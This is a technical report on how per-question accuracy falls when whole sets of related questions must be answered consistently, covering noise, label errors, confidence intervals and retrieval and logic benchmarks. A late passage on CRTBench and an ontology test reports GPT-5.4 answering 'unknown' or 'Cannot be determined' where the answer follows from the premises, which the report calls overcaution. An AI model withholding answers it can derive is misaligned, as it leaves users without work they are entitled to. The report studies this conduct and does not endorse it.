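Raising the temperature lowers the smallest model's accuracy by only three points but its consistency by 29, so average accuracy barely reflects the noise. For Llama 3.3 70B at the lower temperature, 18 of the roughly 20 points of error come from wrong answers that the model repeats, so asking each question several times would remove few of its failures.

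Pinhanez and colleagues treat nine matching answers in ten as equivalent to 99% reliability. This rule is too lenient for question sets. A question that a model answers the same way only 90% of the time still passes the rule in 74% of trials, and five such questions all get their usual answers in only 59% of runs. To estimate how noise affects a set, a tester should use each question's measured share of matching answers rather than a pass mark.

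The effect of noise on a worst-case score depends as much on the number of questions as on the noise in each answer. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses programs to turn each of 501 mathematics problems with images into ten variants with different numbers, shapes or graphs. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the variants and solved all ten variants of 34.7% of the problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the problems, so its errors are heavily concentrated in hard problems. Repeated answers to the same question matched the first one 94.1% of the time, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence that noise is not the main cause of the drop. But ten answers that each match 94.1% of the time would all match in only 54% of cases. This calculation probably overstates the noise on problems GPT-4o can solve, but the noise is still too large to ignore.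 Qwen2-VL-72B's answers matched 98.9% of the time, for which the same calculation gives 90%, so the evidence that noise is not the main cause is much stronger for that model.

Individual problems give better evidence. On 21.8% of them, GPT-4o could solve some variants but failed others in the same way every time. One problem asks whether the function |x − a| is differentiable at x = 0. GPT-4o was right for some values of a and repeatedly wrong for others.

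Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. At zero temperature, a model will always get right a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and will always fail one that it used to get right 40% of the time. This turns the noise into fixed errors, and the all-correct rate then describes the model at a setting that users may never use.

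### Keeping the settings fixed

Answers can also change because the instructions around a question change. Subramaniam, in *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, gave four models 120 pairs of logically related questions under six configurations. These differed in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or in whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Contradictions were roughly twice as common when the two questions of a pair came under different configurations as when both came under the same one. The same-configuration rate is a baseline for how often the models contradict themselves anyway.

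Subramaniam reports p < 0.001 from a pooled chi-squared test. The test treats the comparisons as independent, but many reuse the same 120 pairs, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. The doubling is still a good reason to fix the system prompt and the request for reasoning within every question set, and to report both. No single choice is best for all questions, since step-by-step prompting reduced contradictions on deductive pairs but increased them on abductive pairs, which ask for the best explanation of some facts.

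### Comparing with all versions of a question

As with the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, measuring the drop from the original questions alone overstates it if the rewritten questions are harder. In the tests by Cho and Watson, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 71.4% on the original questions, 66.5% over all six versions, and 45.1% in the worst case. The worst case is 26.3 points below the score on the originals, but the drop from the average over all versions is 21.4 points. The other 4.9 points are due to the rewritten questions being harder. The model also answered at a temperature of 1.0, so the drop includes sampling noise.

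The published scores for open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, contain a mistake. The worst-case score is listed as 61.8%, but accuracy on the original questions was 52.4%. The worst-case score cannot be higher than that accuracy, because the originals are among the six versions it covers. The score for the most frequent answer is listed as 28.1%, so the two scores were probably swapped. Swapping them back would lower the average worst-case score from 45.1% to about 44.2%.

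The difference can be much larger when the rewriting changes the logic. On CRTBench, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it answered both the base question and its contrapositive correctly in only 72.4% of the sets that had a contrapositive. Base accuracy is therefore the wrong starting point for judging how errors combine within those sets.

### Wrong labels

As the audit of *ListQA* showed, a small share of wrong labels can affect a much larger share of sets. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, 90.4% of five-question sets have no wrong labels, and even a perfect model shows a drop of 7.6 points. By the general limits, the share of sets with no wrong labels ranges from 90%, when the wrong labels are spread across different sets, to 98%, when they are gathered in the same sets.

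An imperfect model loses a similar amount. Suppose its true accuracy on yes-or-no questions is 95%, again with independent errors. If 2% of the labels are reversed, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2%, where the last term covers wrong answers that match wrong labels. Its all-correct rate over five questions then falls by about seven points, from 77.4% to 70.3%.

To estimate the error rate, people should check a random sample of whole sets. Checking only the sets that a model failed is a good way to find faults, but it misses wrong labels that the model's wrong answers happen to match. If corrections apply only to failed sets, they can raise the model's score but never lower it.

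### Confidence intervals

GPT-5.4-mini's all-correct rate on CRTBench was 60.3%. Gu and Chen base the margin of error on the number of question sets. With 350 sets, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.603 × 0.397/350), or 5.1 points. Using the 1,750 individual questions would give a misleading margin of 2.3 points. Reducing the margin to two points would require about 2,300 sets.

The per-question score also needs a wider margin of error than usual. Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) quotes, multiplies the score's variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1). With n = 4 questions per set and a within-set correlation of ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so 400 questions in 100 sets carry about as much information as 210 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for groups multiplied the standard error by 1.10 for RACE-H and 3.05 for DROP, which ask several questions about each passage, and by 1.88 for MGSM, which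 gives each mathematics problem in ten languages. By Kish's formula, these increases imply within-set correlations of very roughly 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3.

The most flexible way to get an interval is to resample whole sets. For a test with 350 sets, each round draws 350 sets at random, allowing repeats and keeping every question and repeated answer in each set drawn. The per-question score, the worst-case score, the drop and the independence baseline are then recomputed, along with the observed all-correct rate minus the baseline. After about 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its confidence interval. If the interval for the observed all-correct rate minus the baseline includes zero, the data do not show that errors gather in particular sets or spread out across them.

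When all sets count equally, the drop is the average difference between a set's mean and its minimum. An ordinary standard error of those differences is therefore enough for the drop alone, without resampling. Software such as *evalci* (2026) computes clustered standard errors for the per-question score.

Neither method is reliable with few sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests with known accuracies and checked how often various 95% intervals contained the true value. With 100 independent questions, the standard formula's intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. Resampling also fell short of 95%, and with grouped questions only a Bayesian method built on the beta-binomial model was accurate at every size they tried. For example, if a system gets all 20 of 20 sets right, every resample also gives 100%, so the resampling interval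 has no width. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this older formula for proportions when results are independent and either right or wrong. It suits the all-correct rate because each set counts once.

Repeated grading by a language model needs the same care, because its mistakes on an answer tend to recur. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared a statistical model that treated repeated judgments as independent with a beta-binomial model. The independence model gave intervals about twelve times narrower on one of the two datasets, and it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings.

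## How large the drop is for retrieval-based systems

The first worst-case scores for retrieval-based systems come from RoMQA, which Zhong and colleagues released in 2022. Their best retrieval-based system had an average set F1 of 63.8 out of 100 on single questions, but 37.9 on the lowest-scoring question in each group of related questions, a drop of 25.9 points. Much weaker systems had drops nearly as large, as did a baseline that ignored the questions.

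### RoMQA with a list of candidates

In the closed setting, a system picks the right answers from 100 candidates. Zhong and colleagues trained BART-large, a language model from Facebook, to judge one candidate at a time. In one version, BART read sentences from a two-step search. BM25, which matches words, looked up documents by the candidate's name, and DPR, which compares texts by meaning, kept the sentences closest to the question. A second version read no passages and a third read gold evidence. The comparison also included OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta, with eight worked examples and no passages, and a dummy that accepts every candidate. These are the scores on the test questions:

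| System | Per-question F1 | Worst-case F1 | Drop | Lists exactly right | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART with gold evidence | 95.0 | 83.4 | 11.6 | 71.5% | 38.2% |
| BART with retrieval | 63.8 | 37.9 | 25.9 | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| OPT-175B, eight examples | 38.5 | 15.5 | 23.0 | 0% | 0% |
| BART without passages | 35.5 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Accepting every candidate | 33.5 | 12.8 | 20.7 | 0% | 0% |

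The dummy accepts all 100 candidates for every question, so its drop of 20.7 points comes from differences in how many candidates are right. If k candidates are right, its set F1 is 2k/(k + 100), which is 0.13 for 7 right candidates and 0.57 for 40. A set with one narrow and one broad question therefore produces a large drop even though the dummy treats both the same way. OPT-175B's drop is only 2.3 points larger, so it is weak evidence that the model handles some constraints worse than others. BART without passages scores higher than the dummy on the average question but lower on the weakest one.

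Retrieval hardly changes the drop, which is 25.3 points without passages and 25.9 with them, but it more than triples the worst-case score. BART loses 71% of its per-question score without passages, 41% with retrieval and 12% with gold evidence. Comparing only the absolute drops would miss retrieval's benefit for weak questions, whose average score rose by almost 28 points.

With gold evidence, BART gets 71.5% of lists exactly right. If errors were independent, it would get every list right in 36.6% of sets of three (0.715³), only slightly below the observed 38.2%. But many sets are probably larger, since the training sets average about 4.1 questions. For sets of four, the independence baseline is 26.1%, and matching the observed rate under the beta-binomial model requires a within-set correlation of about 0.2. Errors therefore cluster in hard sets, which makes the drop smaller than it would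 be if the same number of errors were scattered.

With retrieval, the all-correct rate is 0.7%, about 20 times the baseline for sets of three, so errors cluster in the same sets here too. But an all-correct rate this low is of little use for comparing systems, and set F1 is more informative.

### Which questions set the minimum

Zhong and colleagues also examined which features of a question correlate with F1 in the closed setting. Across all questions, F1 rose with the number of right answers (a correlation of 0.49) and fell with the number of positive constraints (−0.22). It also rose slightly when the constraints used relations that apply to many different entities (0.15). Comparing each question with the average of its own set, which is more relevant to a worst-case score, gave stronger correlations of 0.52 for the number of answers and −0.32 for the number of constraints. The question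 with the lowest F1 in a set therefore tends to have fewer right answers and more positive constraints than the others, such as the request for classical pianists born in Paris.

This does not show that models have trouble combining constraints, because each added constraint also tends to shorten the list of right answers, and the same errors lower set F1 more on a short list. A system that misses one right name and adds one wrong name scores 0.5 if the key has two names, but 0.95 if it has 20. A tester would have to compare questions with the same number of right answers but different numbers of constraints to separate the two effects.

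### What gold evidence shows about the search

Replacing the retrieved sentences with gold evidence raises BART's per-question score by 31.2 points and its worst-case score by 45.5. Poor retrieval is therefore probably the larger cause of failures on weak questions, and reading errors may account for the remaining 16.6 points between 83.4 and a perfect score. However, Zhong and colleagues call the gold-evidence setting "overly optimistic", for a reason that affects how much of the 45.5-point gain we can attribute to retrieval.

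Gold evidence contains only sentences that support one of the question's constraints. For the question about pianists born in Paris, the evidence on Claude Helffer includes a sentence that calls him a pianist and another that says he was born in Paris. The evidence on David Fray includes the sentence that calls him a pianist but omits the one that says he was born in Tarbes, because it supports neither constraint. BART can therefore reject Fray because his evidence gives no birthplace, without having to infer that someone born in Tarbes was not born in Paris.

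Even a perfect search of an encyclopedia would return the sentence about Tarbes and leave that step to the model. The 45.5 points therefore combine the benefit of finding the right passages with the benefit of removing the irrelevant ones. A fairer test would give the model a sentence on every candidate's birthplace. The difference between the score on that test and the gold-evidence score would show how much removing the irrelevant passages helps.

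BART makes reading errors even when it is given gold evidence. Mistakes appear in 28.5% of its lists, and about 62% of its sets contain at least one such list.

### RoMQA without candidates

In the open setting, the models write the list themselves, and the score is precision at 10. BART was trained on RoMQA's questions here too, while GPT-3 was given only eight examples.

| System | Per-question precision | Worst-case precision | Drop |
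|---|---|---|---|
| BART with retrieval | 56.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
| BART without passages | 45.7 | 19.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3, eight examples | 12.6 | 1.0 | 11.6 |

Here retrieval narrows the drop by about five points. GPT-3 has the smallest drop in the table, 11.6 points, only because its per-question score is so low, and it keeps 8% of that score. BART with gold evidence drops by the same amount in the closed setting but keeps 88% of its per-question score.

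In their introduction, Zhong and colleagues compare GPT-3's test score of 12.6 with a score of 58.6 for BART with retrieval on the development questions. BART with retrieval scores 56.8 on the test questions, so the gap is 44.2 points rather than 46.0. Most of that gap does not come from retrieval, since BART without passages scores 33.1 points higher than GPT-3. Training on 11,000 similar questions probably explains much of that lead, for example by teaching BART what kind of names the answer key contains.

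All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are a historical reference rather than an estimate for today's systems. It is unclear whether anyone has published a worst-case RoMQA score for a current system. More recent evidence comes from other tests. Some change a constraint, and others change only the context or the wording.

### Pairs that differ by a negation

*NevIR* (2023) is the closest of these to RoMQA's negative constraints. It pairs passages from CONDAQA that are almost identical except for a negation. For example, a box might be locked in one passage and unlocked in the other. Crowdworkers wrote a question for each passage, and a retriever passes only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions. The score is therefore an all-correct rate for sets of two, and the test split has 1,383 sets.

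A retriever that orders the passages at random passes 25% of the pairs. One that ignores negation passes none, because it puts the same passage first both times and so gets exactly one question right. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested old and new systems and found many near that extreme:

| System | How it compares question and passage | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
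| TF-IDF | Counts shared words | 2.0% |
| ColBERTv2 | Compares vectors for each word | 12.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One vector for each text | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | One vector for each text | 39.0% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reads question and passage together | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reads question and passage together | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Reads the question and both passages | 70.1% |
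| o3-mini | Reads the question and both passages, with reasoning | 77.3% |

Systems that read the question together with the passage do better, but they need more computation per search. People score 100%, according to the original study. The table has no per-question scores, so it doesn't show how large the drop is.

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) report both scores in *Preference Is Not Position* and tested the pairs in a realistic search. Three retrievers fetched passages from a collection of about 2,000, and a fixed formula merged their rankings. A reranker, a slower model that reorders the first results, then scored the top 20. The scores cover only the questions for which the search found both passages, nearly all of them. The last two columns give the lowest possible rate for pairs and the independence baseline, both calculated from the per-question score.

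| System | Per-question score | Both right | Drop | Lowest possible | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged rankings | 52.3% | 10.8% | 41.5 | 4.6% | 27.4% |
| With BGE reranker | 69.8% | 43.4% | 26.4 | 39.5% | 48.7% |
| With Qwen3-14B | 77.5% | 59.0% | 18.5 | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The first two systems' rates are clearly below the baseline, while BART's rate with gold evidence is above it. A fixed preference for one of the passages can explain the low rates, but hard pairs cannot, since uneven difficulty between sets pushes the rate above the baseline. The scores imply that the merged rankings get exactly one question right in about 83% of pairs, which usually means the same passage ranked higher for both questions. The share is about 53% with BGE and 37% with Qwen3-14B. The last system's rate is too close to the baseline to tell the two apart.

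Qwen3-14B graded each passage from 0 to 4, and the merged ranking decided the order of passages with equal grades. When the grades differed, the right passage ranked higher 91.9% of the time. Within the top 20, the two passages tied in 27% of questions, usually at the highest grade, and these ties accounted for 61% of the remaining failures. A finer comparison of tied passages might therefore help more than a better search, though Bian and colleagues did not test such a comparison.

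When the all-correct rate is near its minimum, small gains on single questions look large on pairs. If a system already answers one question of a pair correctly, correcting the other raises the all-correct rate by twice as many points as the per-question score. *NSFL* (2026) reports gains of 7 to 10.5 points on single questions and 19 to 25 points on pairs. Its method doubles a passage's score for the negated question and subtracts its score for the question without the negation. It therefore needs both versions, but someone searching normally types only one.

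A good score on pairs also does not guarantee a useful search. Bian and colleagues trained one ranker only on which passage of each pair should come first. It passed 21.2% of pairs, about twice as many as the merged rankings, but the right passage fell from an average rank of 4 to 92. That passage was among the first three results for only 31% of questions, compared with 86% for the merged rankings. Van den Elsen and colleagues found a similar cost when they trained a reranker called MonoT5-base on NevIR. The version that did best on NevIR's validation questions passed 71.3% of test pairs and scored 0.16 on ordinary web searches. Choosing a version by its average on both tasks gave 71.6% and 0.30, so the damage was partly avoidable. (The web-search score averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result in the top ten.)

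### The same query from different people

INSTRUCTIR, the 2024 test in which Oh and colleagues introduced Robustness@k, keeps the query the same and changes the description of the person searching. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and rewrote a passage to suit each one. After filtering, the test had 1,267 queries with about eight descriptions each. Each description has its own right passage, so the test does more than reword queries. But unlike lists of pianists, the results are not logically linked, because finding the right passage for a teacher does not imply which passage suits an engineer.

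The score for each search is nDCG@10. With one correct passage, it is 1 if that passage comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.43 if it comes fourth, and 0 if it is not in the top ten. As a baseline, the table includes a retriever that does not use the descriptions but ranks the query's eight passages in the first eight places. Its mean score is 0.49 and its minimum is 0.32. The other rows come from *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, which compared 33 retrievers in September 2026.

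| Retriever | Mean nDCG@10 | Average minimum | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM | 0.951 | 0.753 | 0.198 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.928 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| LLM2Vec | 0.916 | 0.639 | 0.277 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.906 | 0.602 | 0.304 |
| INSTRUCTOR-large | 0.887 | 0.562 | 0.325 |
| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.277 | 0.489 |
| GTR-large | 0.760 | 0.376 | 0.384 |
| Dummy that ignores the descriptions | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

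The dummy has the smallest drop, so again the drop is informative only alongside the scores. GritLM has a small drop and the highest minimum. BM25 and GTR-large have almost the same mean, but GTR-large's minimum is ten points higher. BM25's mean shows that it benefits from the descriptions on most searches, yet its minimum is below the dummy's.

NV-Embed-v2 seems to be the most striking case, with the second-highest mean but only the twentieth-highest minimum, though these two scores are hard to reconcile. An average minimum of 0.400 means that queries lose an average of 0.6 on their worst search. Spread over the 7.8 searches per query in the original dataset, that is a loss of at least 0.077 per search, so the mean can be at most 0.923, but the published mean is 0.928. Unless the comparison used a different selection of searches or averaged them differently, one of the two scores is wrong.

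INSTRUCTOR-large's results also changed. In 2024, Oh and colleagues reported a mean of 0.488 and a minimum of 0.221, well below the minimum of 0.376 for GTR-large, the model it was built from. They took this as a sign that training on general task instructions can make a retriever worse at following a user's instructions. In the 2026 comparison, INSTRUCTOR-large is far ahead of GTR-large, whose scores hardly changed, so the new results contradict that conclusion for this model. The prompt may be the cause, since the 2026 comparison found that retrievers that take written instructions are very sensitive to wording, and the old mean is about what the dummy gets by ignoring the descriptions.

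Part of the drop may also come from the answer key. When people checked a sample, they chose the intended passage about 76.5% of the time. If their disagreements with the key were independent, they would choose all eight intended passages for only 12% of queries.

### Logical queries with the facts supplied

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested models that received relevant facts before judging a statement. The facts came from knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples like those in Wikidata. A program collected triples within a few links of the statement's subject and kept about 1,000 tokens' worth (a token is a word or part of a word). The models then judged true and false statements, and combinations of statements joined by "and" and "or".

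The simplest sets pair a true statement with a false one made by replacing its object. Ghosh and colleagues count a pair as consistent if the model says "yes" to one and "no" to the other. They do not report how often both answers are right, but their scores imply it. A model that gives the same answer twice gets exactly one right, so with accuracy a and consistency c, the all-correct rate is a − (1 − c)/2. The results for statements from the Freebase graph are as follows, with a rounding error of up to about one point in the all-correct rate:

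| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | All-correct rate | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no facts supplied | 51% | 3% | 2.5% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 77% | 76.5% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90% | 81% | 80.5% | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 53% | 53.5% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 91% | 86.5% | 83% |

Without the facts, Llama 2 7B almost always gives both statements the same answer. Supplying the facts raises its all-correct rate by 74 points and cuts the drop from 48.5 points to 11.5. Retrieval had a much smaller effect on RoMQA's drop, but this task is also much easier, since the model usually only has to find the statement in a list. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B to answer "yes" if the statement was in the list and "no" otherwise, its accuracy and consistency both rose to 99%. The 70B model's low scores in the table are therefore mostly due to misinterpreting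 the task.

Supplying more facts can also lower the all-correct rate. Gemma-2B's rate on these pairs was 84% with 200 tokens of facts and 65% with 1,000. A tester who sees a large drop in a retrieval-based system should try supplying fewer passages before attributing the drop to the model's logic.

These pairs are not true negations, however. In one example, Llama 2 7B accepted both that the Golden Globe for best director went to *Born on the Fourth of July* and that it went to *Chamada a Cobrar*. One award can go to many films, so the second answer is wrong but does not contradict the first. The combined statements are a better test of coherence, because a coherent model that accepts "A and B" must also accept A and B separately. GPT-4o's answers were coherent for 95% of statements with one "and" or "or", 87% of statements of the form "A or (B and C)" and 81% of statements of the form "A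 and (B or C)".

Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. On one set of De Morgan rewrites, Llama 2 13B was 100% consistent but 25% accurate, because it accepted every statement. Further training on Freebase statements raised the average accuracy of three smaller models from 69% to 88% and their average consistency from 74% to 88%, but two of them became less consistent on statements with "or".

### Rewording alone

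Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested systems that decide when to search. They took 500 questions from each of six collections and had a model make them more casual or more convoluted, turn them into statements or commands, and add grammatical errors. A program added spelling errors. People also wrote two new versions of 100 questions from each collection. The right answer stays the same across versions, so the test involves no constraints.

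Changes to how a question is written still lower accuracy. On questions that need several steps, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.6% when spelling errors were added. Some of these errors would confuse people too, such as "childer" for "child" and "ght" for "the". With a different retriever and a method in which the model plans its own searches, accuracy was 59.2% for the original wording, 45.8% with spelling errors and 43.4% for the versions written by people. The last figure comes from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is up to ten points.

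Much of the drop arises partway through the search. One question asks whether *Harvest: 3,000 Years* or *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* has the older director. The system began with nearly the same two searches for the original wording and for a hasty human rewording. For the rewording, it then searched for a Korean film called *Harvest 3000 Years* and missed the passages it needed. Jang and colleagues found that the more a system's later searches differed from those for the original question, the more often they failed to find a relevant passage.

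The decision to search is also unstable. For one model, at least one of the two human versions changed that decision in up to 55% of cases. Repeating the original question unchanged would show how much of this is sampling noise.

Jang and colleagues report the average accuracy over all questions for each type of rewording, not the lowest score for each question, so their results give only an upper bound on the worst-case score. A system that answers a question correctly in every version also answers it correctly in the hardest version. If the averages for the self-planned searches held for the same questions, at most 43.4% of questions could be right in every version, and the true share could be far lower.

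## How large the drop is for language models without retrieval

Language models that answer from memory, or from a few premises in the prompt, have no retrieval step that can fail. In published results for these models, the drop from accuracy on single questions to scores on whole sets ranges from under two points to 57. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, mainly in the number of questions per set and in how much the questions vary in difficulty.

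### Gaps of 36 to 57 points

The widest gaps come from ConsistencyBench, which *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduced in 2026. It has 1,904 questions in 493 sets, and the 18 models tested include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-4.1 has the highest set score, 46.7%, and answers 83.0% of single questions correctly. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranges from 36 to 57 percentage points.

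The sets average 3.9 questions, so at 83.0% accuracy the independence baseline is about 49%. The margin of error on 493 sets is 4.4 points. If GPT-4.1's set score of 46.7% is an all-correct rate, the model does about as well as one whose errors are independent of the sets. If the score only rules out contradictions, the all-correct rate could be well below 46.7%, and GPT-4.1's errors would then be spread across more sets than chance predicts.

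A 57-point gap is harder to explain by chance, because independent errors on equally hard questions produce a drop of at most 46 points in sets of this size, at an accuracy of 62%. Under the general limits on the all-correct rate, a 57-point drop is possible only if the model answers between 57% and 80% of the questions correctly and gets every question right in at most 23% of the sets.

One possible cause is a question type that is much harder than the rest. If a model gets 90% on three types and 20% on the fourth, its average is 72.5%, but the product of the four accuracies is 14.6%, a drop of 58 points. Another is a bias toward one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) has an extreme example from July 2026, the very small model Qwen3 0.6B, which says "yes" to nearly everything:

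| Does the inference hold? | Form of the question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Affirmative | Yes | 99.7% |
| Yes | Negated | No | 16.0% |
| No | Affirmative | No | 3.0% |
| No | Negated | Yes | 87.8% |

The four accuracies average 51.6%, about what guessing would give. If a tester paired the affirmative and negated forms of each inference, the model could get both right in at most 16.0% of the pairs where the inference holds and 3.0% of the others. Accuracy would therefore drop by at least 42 points when both answers must be right. If errors were independent and the questions equally hard, the drop could not exceed 25 points.

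The number of questions matters as much as any of this. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), published in September, models had to match several questions about an article with answers from a shared pool. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, with the independence baseline calculated from its accuracy:

| Questions in a group | Accuracy | All-correct rate | Independence baseline | Drop |
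|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.5% | 34.8% | 33.6% | 34.7 |
| 4 | 67.8% | 24.6% | 21.1% | 43.2 |
| 5 | 65.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 49.0 |
| 6 | 63.9% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 54.9 |

Only the shared pool and the article link these questions, and the all-correct rates are slightly above the baseline. Yet the drop reaches 55 points with groups of six. On its own, that number might look like a serious failure of logic.

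The ranking on ConsistencyBench is also odd. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, beats newer models and o3, a model built for reasoning. The newer models may contradict themselves more, but their answers may also disagree with the answer key on matters of convention. CRTBench offers a case where this may be happening.

### When the rewrites are harder than the original

In CRTBench, a test by Gu and Chen, each set has a base question and four logical rewrites, and a set counts as correct only if all five answers are right. They ran the models in April 2026. "High" means that the model ran with its reasoning effort set to high, and the last four columns show scores for the most common rewrites.

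| Model | Base question | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
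| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini seems to fall by 38.6 points, from 98.9% to 60.3%, but the rewrites are harder than the base question. If errors on the four rewrites were independent, multiplying their scores would give an expected 57%, or about 59% after allowing for the 60 sets that have no contrapositive. The observed 60.3% is within the margin of error of that figure. GPT-5.4-mini is bad at contrapositives and double negations, but its errors occur in the same sets about as often as chance would predict.

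The drop as this report defines it is also smaller than 38.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini gets roughly 90% of the questions right on average across all five versions, so its drop is about 30 points. GPT-5.4 averages roughly 96%, with a drop of about 10 points, and o4-mini's drop is under two points.

These averages are estimates because the rewrite columns don't quite match their caption. Gu and Chen define each column as the share of sets in which the model answers both the base question and the rewrite correctly. Every set has a negation flip, so the negation-flip score could never exceed accuracy on base questions, but o4-mini has 99.1% for negation flips and 98.6% for base questions. The columns can't be counting correct answers to the rewrite alone either. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 38 of the 350 double negations, so it got at most 312 (89.1%)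 right, but the table lists 95.4%.

The numbers do fit if a rewrite passes whenever its answer agrees with the answer to the base question, even when both are wrong. This makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, which got 346 of the 350 base questions right. At most four of its agreements on the contrapositive can be shared errors, so it got both answers right in between 71.0% and 72.4% of sets. The rewrite columns may overstate the accuracy of a model that gets more base questions wrong.

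Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, rather than changes in surface wording, cause the inconsistency, because the score was 72.4% for the contrapositive and 98.7% for the passive. That is probably right for the contrapositive, but the score for double negations is harder to interpret because their wording is ambiguous.

### What reasoning effort changes

Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's all-correct rate from 60.3% to 85.4%. Adding an instruction to think step by step to the prompt raised it only to 61.7%, which is within the margin of error, and did not change GPT-5.4's rate. Anyone measuring a worst-case score should therefore record the reasoning setting as well as the prompt.

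For GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort appeared to make no difference at all. The rate was 86.6% both times. But Gu and Chen also break the scores down by category, with 50 sets in each, and the unchanged total hides large movements in opposite directions:

| Category | Sets fully right, no reasoning | Sets fully right, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 47 |
| Conditional fallacies | 42 | 49 |
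| Propositional logic | 43 | 50 |
| Quantifiers | 46 | 10 |
| The other three categories together | 147 | 147 |

With reasoning, the model answered 36 more sets entirely correctly across three categories, which raised the all-correct rate for those categories from 85.7% to 97.7%, but it answered 36 fewer in the quantifier category. The loss comes from the 119 "Cannot be determined" answers described earlier. Each of the 40 quantifier sets that the model failed with reasoning contains at least one of these answers. Without reasoning, the model gave that answer to only five of the 250 quantifier questions.

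Whether reasoning helps GPT-5.4 depends on whether those 119 answers are really errors. If they are correct under modern logic's convention for empty classes, the apparent lack of improvement comes from mistakes in the answer key, and reasoning improves the model by about 12 points.

*When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) provides independent evidence on the other side. It tested GPT-5.4 on questions whose answers follow from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and their properties. GPT-5.4 made 101 errors on the main set, and in 99 of them it answered "unknown" when "no" followed from the premises. Some of these questions depended on two classes that cannot share a member, and others on a property that can have only one value. For example, if a policy has exactly one premium and the record gives it as 500, the premium is not below 300. These answers don't depend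 on any convention about empty classes, so GPT-5.4 does sometimes answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. Three other models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax 2.7, made at most two errors each on a smaller set of similar questions, though under different settings.

That makes overcaution a believable explanation for CRTBench too. But overcaution doesn't explain why the caution is so concentrated in one category, when the model with reasoning got nearly everything else right. Many of the 119 may well be due to errors in the answer key.

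GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. With reasoning, its score on contrapositives rose from 72.4% to 94.5%, but its score on quantifier rewrites fell from 90% to 70%. Only 60 sets have a quantifier rewrite, but the fall still amounts to 12 sets.

### Accepting the premises and denying the conclusion

Some tests count contradictions instead of wrong answers. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* introduces ECF-Bench, which has 3,200 question sets. A model judges each premise and the conclusion in separate queries, and fails a set if it accepts the premises but denies the conclusion that follows from them. For example, it might agree that David Fray was born in Tarbes and that Tarbes is in France, but deny that Fray was born in France. Z3, a solver, certified the answer key. Seven models failed between 17% and 58% of the time, depending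 on the depth of the reasoning and its logical form. GPT-4 (2023) had an overall failure rate of 18.7%.

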